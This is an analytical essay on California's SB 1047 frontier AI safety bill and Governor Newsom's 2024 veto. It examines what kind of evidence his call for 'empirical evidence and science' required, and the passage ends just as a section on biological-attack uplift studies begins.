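# The demand for evidence in Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

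## What was SB 1047, and what is evidence-based policy?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models to take safety measures. It aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty weapons and ruinous cyberattacks. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. One of his reasons, given in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that any such regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". This demand belongs to a tradition called evidence-based policy, which began in medicine and has meant different things in the fields that later adopted it.

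### Who wrote the bill and which models it covered

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an early version. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

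The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". These were models whose training used more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) and required computing that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The smallest computing cluster that the bill regulated had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, it would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the operations threshold. A company that further trained an existing covered model also produced a covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

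These conditions measure the computing power and money that went into a model, not what it can do or where people use it. An earlier version of the bill also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, but that clause was removed. From 2027, a state agency would have revised the operation counts every year, while the dollar amounts would only have been adjusted for inflation.

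### The harms and the duties

The bill's term for the disasters it addressed was "critical harm". A covered model, or a modified copy of one, had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and the harm had to be one of these:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
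- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This makes its definition of harm close to what researchers call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines.

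Most of the duties applied at specific stages of developing and releasing a model. Before training began, the bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written "safety and security protocol". The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the protocol, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests.

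Once a model was in use, the bill's requirements were mostly about checking and reporting. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer's compliance every year. A senior officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the state attorney general. The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or the failure of its controls, to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Companies could not have stopped employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, or retaliated against those who did. These protections would have covered contractors, as well as unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

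Two of the duties are easy to overstate. Under the final text, developers would have had to publish a redacted copy of their safety plans, send the attorney general that same copy, and show the full version on request. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described this as developers submitting their safety plans to the attorney general. The shutdown duty would have covered only training runs and the models and copies that the developer controlled. A company that had put a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online for anyone to download would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines.

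Nearly all of this is process regulation, which sets rules for how developers work and what they must document or report. One clause was substantive, meaning that it limited what developers could do with their systems. It barred them from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything much beyond training and testing, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or enable a critical harm. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

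The bill would have let the attorney general seek fines for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were roughly $10 million and $30 million. A company that only neglected its paperwork could have faced a court order, but not these fines.

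The spring 2024 version was considerably harsher. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April, developers would have had to decide before training whether they could reasonably rule out that a model had a hazardous capability, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The final text contains neither the perjury clause nor the division. It has a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. The legislature amended the bill ten times, so a criticism from that spring may well concern a clause that was not in the bill sent to the governor.

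### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists the Assembly votes by name, and the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the dates and Senate counts. Newsom received the bill on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September.

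A veto message is the letter a California governor sends to return an unsigned bill to the house where it began and explain the veto. The reasons given have no force of law and can be routine. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) shows that Newsom cited a $44.9 billion budget shortfall in another 2024 veto message, on a bill about zero-emission vehicles. A veto message also puts before the legislature the question of whether the bill shall become law "notwithstanding the objections of the Governor". The California State Assembly's agenda (2024) gave lawmakers 60 days, not counting joint recesses, to take up such a question, in a session that ended on 30 November.

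Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 had just received 30 votes in the Senate, where an override needs 27, but only 48 in the Assembly, where it needs 54. The Senate never voted on an override, so the veto stood.

### Where evidence-based policy comes from

For most of its history, medicine relied on the judgment of experienced doctors and on reasoning about how the body works. The British physician Archie Cochrane argued in 1972 that many common treatments had never been fairly tested, and that randomized trials should decide which ones a health service paid for. In such a trial, chance determines which patients get the treatment, so a difference in outcomes between the groups is probably due to the treatment and not to who chose to take it. In 1992 a group led by Gordon Guyatt at McMaster University in Canada presented "evidence-based medicine" as a new way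 to teach medicine.

A case from 1989 shows what the reformers were worried about. Doctors knew that people who had irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, so prescribing the drugs seemed obvious. When American researchers finally ran a large randomized trial, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

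Governments, prominently Britain's, borrowed the idea in the 1990s. In the United States, Congress passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 with bipartisan support, and President Donald Trump signed it on 14 January 2019. The Evidence Act, as it is usually called, requires federal agencies to plan what they need to find out, appoint officials responsible for evaluation and for data, and make more of their data public. It defines evidence narrowly, as information from statistical activities with a statistical purpose. It does not bind the states, and it contains no general rule that an agency must prove a harm before acting on it. Two years later, the Biden administration committed agencies to decisions "guided by the best available science and data", in a memorandum quoted in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026).

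### Why fields accept different evidence

A randomized trial needs many similar cases, outcomes that arrive reasonably soon, and a treatment that researchers may ethically give to some people and withhold from others. Drug research often has all of these. Climate science and nuclear engineering are considered scientific even though they lack such trials. Climate scientists have only one planet to study, so they rely on physical models checked against past records. Nuclear engineers can't test safety by melting down reactors, so they estimate how often each pump and valve fails and work out how failures might combine.

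Evidence-based policy is difficult for AI because the harms at issue in SB 1047 are rare or unprecedented and the science of measuring AI systems is young. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened at the veto, contrasts AI with medicine. Because AI's scientific foundations are so immature, the report interprets evidence broadly, as "systematic analysis that pays careful attention to emerging scientific knowledge" and to the wider setting of the technology. This includes historical cases, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Such a broad definition seems sensible for a field that can't run decisive experiments, but it gives a governor little help in identifying bills that don't meet it.

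A rule's evidentiary standard is how much evidence, and what kind, is required before the rule is adopted. The standard depends on which mistake one most wants to avoid. An American civil court generally decides on what is more likely than not, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call evidence irreplaceable in policymaking but warn that too high a standard leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks.

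Who presents the evidence also matters. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examines the evidence people cite in comments on proposed federal AI policy. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the options toward a policy they favor, from "honest brokers", who use it to widen the options. An advocate's evidence may be sound, but it is unlikely to be complete.

### Three things evidence can show

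A call for evidence is incomplete unless it specifies what the evidence should show. In an argument about regulation, that could be that a harm has happened, that a harm is likely, or that a proposed rule would reduce it. These claims require different methods to test, and proving one can leave the others unproven.

Showing that a harm has happened requires records, such as death certificates, insurance claims or incident reports, and a way to trace the harm to its cause. This is the strongest kind of evidence and the easiest to explain to a legislature. But anyone who requires it before regulating a catastrophic risk must wait until the first catastrophe has happened.

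The absence of past harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual statistical convention, we can rule out any *p* that would have given such a record less than a 5 percent chance. For large *n*, that means any *p* above about 3/*n*, so it would take some 3,000 years without a disaster to show, from the record alone, that the annual risk is below one in a thousand. ChatGPT was not quite two years old when Newsom vetoed the bill, and two years without a disaster rule out only an annual risk above about 78 percent. Even this overstates what the record shows, because the calculation assumes that the danger stays constant while the models keep changing.

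Evidence that a harm is likely therefore has to come from something other than a count of past disasters. Researchers can test what a model is able to do, measure how fast its abilities are growing, study near misses, or reason from similar technologies. Each method requires a further inference from what was measured to what will happen in the world. A model that answers hard questions about viruses has shown an ability, but whether anyone will use it to start an epidemic also depends on laboratories, materials and motives, which the test doesn't measure. The legislature's own findings in SB 1047 make only the weakest kind of claim about likelihood, that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats, including weapons of mass destruction. They include no claim that a critical harm had occurred and no estimate of the probability of one. Legislative findings seldom include either,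 and whether better evidence existed outside the bill is disputed.

That leaves the question of whether a rule would work, which people often skip once they are convinced that the danger is real. The heart drugs are one warning against skipping it. Another is the American programs that for years took teenagers at risk of crime into prisons to frighten them out of it. Juvenile crime was real and more of it was likely, but in randomized trials the teenagers who made the visits went on to offend more often than those who didn't. For SB 1047, the question is whether written protocols, audits and incident reports would make a critical harm less probable, and whether the 10^26 threshold would catch the models that matter. Someone could think an AI catastrophe quite likely and still answer no, while someone who thinks it improbable could support the bill because the precautions are cheap. Evidence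 can inform that judgment, but it can't settle how much a small reduction in a terrible risk is worth.

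## What did the veto message say about evidence?

Newsom's veto message is three pages long, and its argument about evidence takes up two paragraphs near the end. They follow praise for California's AI industry and a separate objection that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by risk. Both supporters and opponents of the bill found something to agree with in those two paragraphs.

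### The argument in order

Newsom began by agreeing with the bill's author, Wiener, that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before it acts. He wrote that the state had to have safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for "bad actors". He attached no conditions to this, such as research first confirming the danger.

Newsom did not accept that California had to "settle for a solution" not guided by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, which means a study, based on measurements, of how AI capabilities have changed and where they are heading.

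Much of the argument depends on the word "settle", which frames the choice as one between this bill and a better-informed one. But the immediate result of a veto was no law. Vetoing the bill is consistent with refusing to wait for a catastrophe only if the better bill arrives first, and Newsom gave no date for it. In a press release that day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he promised to work toward a solution "thoughtfully — and swiftly".

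The next paragraph of the message concerns who should regulate. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", Newsom wrote, especially if Congress did not act, but it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". This condition is stricter than the one in the previous paragraph, where he wanted a solution *informed by* an analysis. Lawmakers could meet that earlier condition by reading a study before they wrote the rule, even if the study was inconclusive. A rule *based on* evidence has to rest on what the study found, so an inconclusive study would not be enough.

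This counts against SB 1047 only if the bill lacked such evidence. Newsom implied that it did by declining to "settle", but he never argued the point. He then moved on to examples of work he considered better founded.

### Whom he was answering

Newsom also disagreed with people who saw "no problem here to solve" and with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's potential effects on national security. He named nobody, but opponents of the bill had expressed both views. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from San Jose, and several colleagues had claimed in an open letter to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons (quoted in Casper et al.). OpenAI had argued in a letter to Wiener that August that the federal government should regulate frontier models, partly because of the national security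 stakes.

Newsom vetoed the bill, as its opponents wanted, but rejected two of their arguments for a veto. That rejection is narrower than it looks. Finding little evidence of a harm is not quite the same as denying that there is a problem, so Newsom could reject the denial and still complain about the lack of evidence.

Casper and colleagues treat Lofgren's letter and the veto as making the same objection, that the bill targeted future risks nobody had observed. This captures some of Newsom's language but is hard to reconcile with his refusal to wait for a major catastrophe, since acting before the first catastrophe means acting on a risk that has not yet come true. *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, an essay celebrating the veto, takes a similar view. It contrasts the bill's missing trajectory analysis with federal work on "demonstrable risks" and applauds the governor for backing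 evidence-based regulation.

### The work he held up as a model

Newsom gave three examples of policy work "rooted in science and fact". They are the best guide to what he meant by evidence, because he otherwise described it only in general terms.

Newsom credited the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was then writing guidance on the national security risks of AI, with guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety". The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose name the message gets slightly wrong. Its draft guidance from that July, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covers more than demonstrable risks. It deals with harms that were already happening, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and also with "emerging" ones, such as a model that helps someone develop a new biological weapon.

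The draft asks developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before they build it. It tells them to find similar models with measured capabilities, predict how the new model will compare, and judge how uncertain the prediction is. If the prediction is uncertain and a serious risk is possible, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests measuring the model repeatedly during development. This amounts to a small trajectory analysis for each new model.

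The institute issued the draft even though it warned that the effect of scale on performance is difficult to predict, that an inexpensive early test may suggest a danger which more realistic tests don't confirm, and that the link between a measured capability and actual harm is often unclear. The guidance was voluntary, which makes it easier to justify on limited evidence than a law with fines, and it was still unfinished when Newsom cited it. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on a second draft until March 2025.

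SB 1047 also relied on the institute that Newsom cited against it. The California Legislature's final text required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and required the state's audit rules and safety guidance to be at least consistent with it.

His second example was the state's risk analyses. An executive order he issued in September 2023 had told state security agencies to study how generative AI could threaten California's energy infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. On the day of the veto he signed SB 896, which requires the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to analyze such threats to critical infrastructure generally. The California Governor's Office announced that water systems would come next and communications shortly after. No AI system had caused a mass casualty event, so these analyses are about hypothetical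 harm. But studies restrict nobody, so it is reasonable to start one on less evidence than one would want for a law.

Newsom's remaining example was the "over a dozen bills" he had signed in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks". The Governor's Office counted 17, although its list has 18 entries. Most fit the description, since they deal with sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive election material and digital copies of performers, and there were known cases of each. Others fit poorly. One only gives California law a uniform definition of AI, another has a state commission consider AI literacy for school curricula, and a third, SB 896, covers mass casualty events.

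### The Dreamforce remarks

Newsom had used some of this language twelve days before the veto. On 17 September he spoke with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at Dreamforce, the company's conference in San Francisco. On stage, he signed several bills on election deepfakes, called the bills he had signed that day "surgical", and contrasted them with SB 1047. According to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle story, he then asked, "what are the demonstrable risks of AI and what are the hypothetical risks?"

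Newsom added, "I can't solve for everything," which Fortune (2024) took as a sign that he was still weighing the two kinds of risk. He didn't dismiss the hypothetical kind. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes him as feeling "a deep sense of responsibility to address some of those more extreme concerns", which he thought even the technology's strongest promoters shared.

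His stated worries that day were largely economic. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he told the audience, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He was concerned about a chilling effect on AI development, particularly on open-source developers. He also said the outcome of bills like SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times. He may have been joking, but the remark doesn't describe a decision based on data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46 to 20 percent that day.

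Newsom's vocabulary changed between Dreamforce and the veto. "Hypothetical" does not appear in the veto message, and "trajectory analysis" does not appear in the Dreamforce remarks that these outlets reported. The change matters because someone who sorts risks into demonstrable and hypothetical will tend to put off the hypothetical ones, while trajectory analysis helps determine which of those to take seriously. But the message kept "demonstrable" a few lines below "trajectory", so it combines two approaches that are in tension.

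### Present harm or future harm?

Evidence could show that a harm has happened, that it is likely, or that a rule would reduce it. The veto message offers some support for reading Newsom as asking for any one of these.

The argument that Newsom required evidence of past harm rests on his adjectives. He wrote of "real threats", "actual threats", "demonstrable risks" and "specific, known risks", and praised other bills for responding to "current" ones. If these words mean that harm must come first, he contradicted himself, since he had just agreed not to wait for a catastrophe. But he only ruled out waiting for a *major* catastrophe, so he might have been content to wait for a minor one, such as a failed attack or a damaging but survivable break-in. That policy would be coherent if dangerous AI reliably caused small incidents before large ones, but he didn't claim that it does.

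The word "trajectory" points to likely harm rather than past harm, because a trajectory includes what is still to come. "Proactive" and the reference to "potential" national security implications also point to likely harm. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), a scholarly comparison of AI law in the EU, China and the United States, interprets the planned analysis as "empirically-based predictions of future frontier model capabilities". The California Governor's Office said the analysis would cover frontier models, their capabilities and their "attendant risks", and gave the work to a group of experts announced on the day of the veto. The group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, has a section called "Evidence-Based Policymaking Beyond Observed Harms", so they evidently did not think Newsom had asked only for evidence of past harm. Even "demonstrable" can fit this reading, because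 a laboratory can demonstrate that a model gives competent help with a weapon without anyone building the weapon.

Finally, Newsom questioned the remedy. He considered the "solution" uninformed, wrote that strategies for dealing with catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", and feared that the bill would give the public "a false sense of security". Even someone certain of the danger could share these doubts about whether the rules would work. A trajectory analysis could help lawmakers decide which models a rule should cover and how soon it would become outdated, but it could not show whether audits and written safety plans make an attack less likely.

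The most consistent interpretation seems to be that Newsom wanted California to study where AI was heading, then adopt rules based on the findings before harm occurred. This fits nearly every sentence of the message, provided that "demonstrable" and "known" include dangers shown by tests. He never ruled out the stricter interpretation, so opponents of the next bill can still use it.

### How much evidence would have been enough?

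Newsom named a kind of study but didn't say what it would have to find. His message doesn't give a probability, name a capability that would count as dangerous, specify a test that a model might fail or set a deadline. Its only statistic about AI is that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If the legislature had commissioned a trajectory analysis and it had found that models were improving quickly at biology, legislators could not have worked out from the message whether this justified SB 1047, a milder bill or another study.

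This is a common failing in calls for evidence. A 2024 article by seventeen researchers argued for science- and evidence-based AI policy and set out milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks and research on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues write that these milestones are easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell what it would mean to reach them. In Newsom's defense, governors don't normally include research specifications in a veto letter.

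Newsom's treatment of his own forecasts is harder to excuse. He wrote that AI capabilities "continue to scale at an impressive pace" and that smaller models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than large ones. He cited no evidence for either statement, though both may well be true. If a governor can reject a bill partly on an unsupported forecast, it is unclear why a legislature can't pass one on the same basis.

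Newsom could have argued that a law imposes costs and a veto leaves things as they are, so people who want a new law should carry the heavier burden of proof. He didn't, and this common and respectable view fits awkwardly with his insistence that safety protocols must be adopted. If he had already decided that the state needed protocols, he still had to show that these particular ones were wrong.

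### Would the bill have kept pace?

Newsom ended the paragraph on trajectory analysis by writing that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He did not mention that SB 1047 contained provisions for this. During the summer, a California State Assembly committee had proposed amendments to let a state body update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027, and a version of that power stayed in the bill.

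The final text of SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to revise the thresholds every year. The revised definition had to reflect technological developments and "scientific literature", and it had to apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to consider how much computing had gone into covered models that were reasonably likely to cause or enable such harm. To comply, it would have needed something much like a trajectory analysis each year.

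Developers would also have had to review their safety protocols each year, taking into account changes in the model's capabilities and the industry's best practices, and reassess their safeguards. The state would have issued new guidance annually. The duty to take reasonable care would also have changed over time without any amendment, since a court could compare a developer's precautions with those of its peers.

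The yearly revisions would not have covered the $100 million minimum cost. Computing tends to get cheaper, and developers learn to do more with it, so a dangerous model might in time have cost less than the minimum. Only the legislature could then have brought it under the law. The first revision was not due until January 2027, and the old numbers would have stayed in force if the agency missed that date.

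Newsom could have based a fair criticism on these gaps, but it would have justified amending only one number. The annual revisions would have met much of his demand as he phrased it, but not the demand for analysis *before* the law, because the agency would have started its work only after the law had passed.

### Replies from Mowshowitz and Wiener

Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered the message line by line. His best point is about the sentence on safety protocols. He argues that SB 1047 would mainly have required companies that spend $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. It is hard to understand why a governor who insists on protocols would veto that bill. Mowshowitz also asks why someone who wants to regulate how people use AI would not want "to find out what models are capable of". The question is fair, because Newsom had just asked for evidence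 about capabilities and the bill would have made developers test for them.

Mowshowitz concludes that Newsom's stated reasons were a cover for lobbying, presidential ambitions, or worry about the industry. The text of the message can't establish that. Newsom's Dreamforce remarks do show that he was thinking about the economy, but a person can worry about an industry and also want better evidence. Mowshowitz reports finding one person, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who took at least some of the message as sincere. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly welcomed Newsom's interest in finding the right rules, which Mowshowitz attributes to diplomacy. Though he criticizes Newsom harshly, Mowshowitz thinks the governor clearly wanted to act before any harm occurred, without waiting for Washington, and gives him full credit for that.

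Wiener responded in a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. According to Wiener, Newsom complained in the veto message that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and said that the risks were urgent but the state must be cautious. Wiener argued that some of the leading minds in AI had helped to write SB 1047, and that "any implication that it is not based in empirical evidence is patently absurd". He was still glad that Newsom agreed the risks were real and that California had a part in reducing them.

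The statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office does not support a phrase as strong as "patently absurd." To back the bill, it cites endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety and 73 percent had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about AI reaching dangerous groups. This expert opinion is a good deal of evidence that informed people were worried. But the statement includes no measurement of what AI models could do, which is what Newsom had asked for, and nothing on whether the bill's rules would reduce the danger.

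Wiener's complaint about timing was stronger. He wrote that he would have welcomed this input while there was still time to change the bill. The bill went through ten rounds of amendments, which gave the governor's staff plenty of chances to ask for a trajectory analysis or explain what one should contain. The Los Angeles Times reported that in a veto message on driverless trucks, released the day before the one on SB 1047, Newsom wrote that he had offered several amendments and that they had been turned down. The SB 1047 message mentions no such offer.

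## Did SB 1047 lack evidence in 2024?

Opponents of SB 1047 had been saying all summer that it lacked evidence before Newsom said so, and Lofgren set out the complaint in detail in an August letter to Wiener. By then researchers had run two experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. OpenAI published further test results between the bill's passage and the veto.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

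Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told Wiener in her letter of 7 August that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could cause a critical harm. Lofgren wrote that no standardized tests could settle this with confidence, and that the guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist.

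She also saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation, which she thought the bill largely ignored. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety", and the veto message uses the same phrase, which may have come from her. On the day of the veto, she repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk "should be based on empirical data".

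Lofgren's doubts about the tests weaken her doubts about the danger, because if nobody has good tests for dangerous capabilities, it isn't very reassuring that nobody has found much. Her footnote cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on models that anyone can download. They concluded that existing research was insufficient to say how much risk such models add. That supports Lofgren's literal claim that there was little evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the risk was small.

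Wiener (2024) replied four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that the risks were "well-documented". OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and NIST listed them as a concern. He quoted an expert who had tested one of the models and thought such tools "had gone from absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. Wiener listed nine other California bills on the harms he was accused of ignoring, such as deepfakes and discrimination.

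Wiener also had a partial answer about the missing guidance. NIST had published a detailed draft in July, and the largest developers had made safety commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear. That is a fair point about timing, but the draft and the commitments did not supply the tests that Lofgren said were missing.

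Most of Wiener's evidence was testimony from people who knew the models well. It deserves some weight, especially when companies admit risks in their own products, but it includes no measurements. Neither letter mentioned the two experiments, which had been public since January, though Lofgren, at least, would have found one of them useful.

### How much evidence did the critics want?

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill. GovTech quotes their concern that it would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". The Assembly then amended the bill. On 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, and credited Wiener with "great improvements", but they still saw a "lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law.

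Eight trade associations and policy groups went further, calling the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" in a letter that NetChoice (2024) published and signed. The copy in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is dated 27 August. The groups pointed out that nobody had ever misused one of these models to cause a mass casualty event. They also quoted what they called the latest independent research, according to which language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so "pose no existential threat to humanity".

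The quotation comes from a news release about the study, and it doesn't bear on most of the bill. A chatbot could help someone plan an attack with a known virus without teaching itself anything, because it would only have to pass on and explain what it learned in training. The bill also covered harms far short of the end of humanity, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. At most, the study is relevant to the clause on models that act with limited human oversight.

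Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), the seventeen researchers whose milestones Casper and colleagues found vague, made a more careful demand for evidence five days before the veto. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, they argued that if policymakers choose "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They warned that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

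The researchers sensibly hold that the more a law demands, the more evidence it needs. But they define neither "highly committal" nor "high", so their principle doesn't settle how much evidence SB 1047 needed. Lofgren and Eshoo called the bill restrictive. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues supported it in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), calling it "remarkably light-touch" because it required no license and let companies assess their own risks. People who agreed about the evidence could therefore disagree about whether it was enough, because they judged the bill's burden differently.

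In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues recommended more disclosure by developers of advanced models, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and laboratory tests to give early warning. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a specific new capability, to policy responses agreed in advance. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in the journal *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) added that policy should also help to generate evidence.

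The newsletter Transformer noticed the sudden popularity of "evidence-based policy" and took the implication to be that SB 1047 had no evidence behind it.

### What is marginal risk?

Much of the disagreement turned on marginal risk. Suppose that a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium. That sounds alarming, but if the same explanation is in a library book, removing the chatbot would make almost nobody safer. The relevant quantity is a difference:

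marginal risk = risk with the model − risk with existing tools only

Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. Analysts first specify the threat, then assess how serious it already is and how well existing defenses handle it, and then look for evidence that the model makes it worse. They also ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the assumptions behind their answer. The researchers found that people who disagreed about the dangers of open models had often studied different steps of the procedure.

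Total risk and marginal risk can justify different policies. If nearly all of the danger comes from information already online, a rule for AI developers will do little to reduce it, and the state might do better to control laboratory supplies.

A small marginal risk can still be serious. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, the increase would be very hard to detect, yet it would amount to an average of 100 extra deaths a year. The baseline also matters. If researchers compare each new model only with the one before it, each increase in risk may look harmless while the total keeps growing. Comparing every model with a search engine, the baseline Bommasani and colleagues chose, avoids this problem.

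Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, defined marginal risk more strictly. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, published a few months after the veto, Casado (2024) described it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy, and he wanted new rules only "once we understand the marginal risks". On his definition, a model that doubled the number of people able to carry out a familiar kind of attack might not pose a marginal risk, because the attack would not be new. He supported his view with past false alarms, such as the fear in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The example shows that experts can be wrong about a particular model, but GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a page, so its harmlessness is weak evidence that its successors are safe.

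### Had any of these harms happened?

SB 1047 did not lack evidence in 2024, though by September nobody had documented a case in which an AI model caused or materially enabled one of the bill's critical harms. The trade groups were right about this, and Wiener didn't claim otherwise in his reply to Lofgren.

The models that the bill covered could not have had a record of harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June that the bill addressed models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

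The record of biological terrorism without AI also favors the skeptics. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks of the previous 50 years, or about 0.017 percent. The median number of deaths in those 36 attacks was zero. Either very few terrorists want to use such weapons or the weapons are very hard to make, and probably both. But if difficulty is a large part of the explanation, a tool that made the weapons easier to make would leave the old record a poor guide to future attacks.

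### Two experiments on planning a biological attack

Researchers can measure marginal risk directly with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without an AI model. Two such studies appeared in January 2024. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the studies' results were the best measurements available to the legislature.

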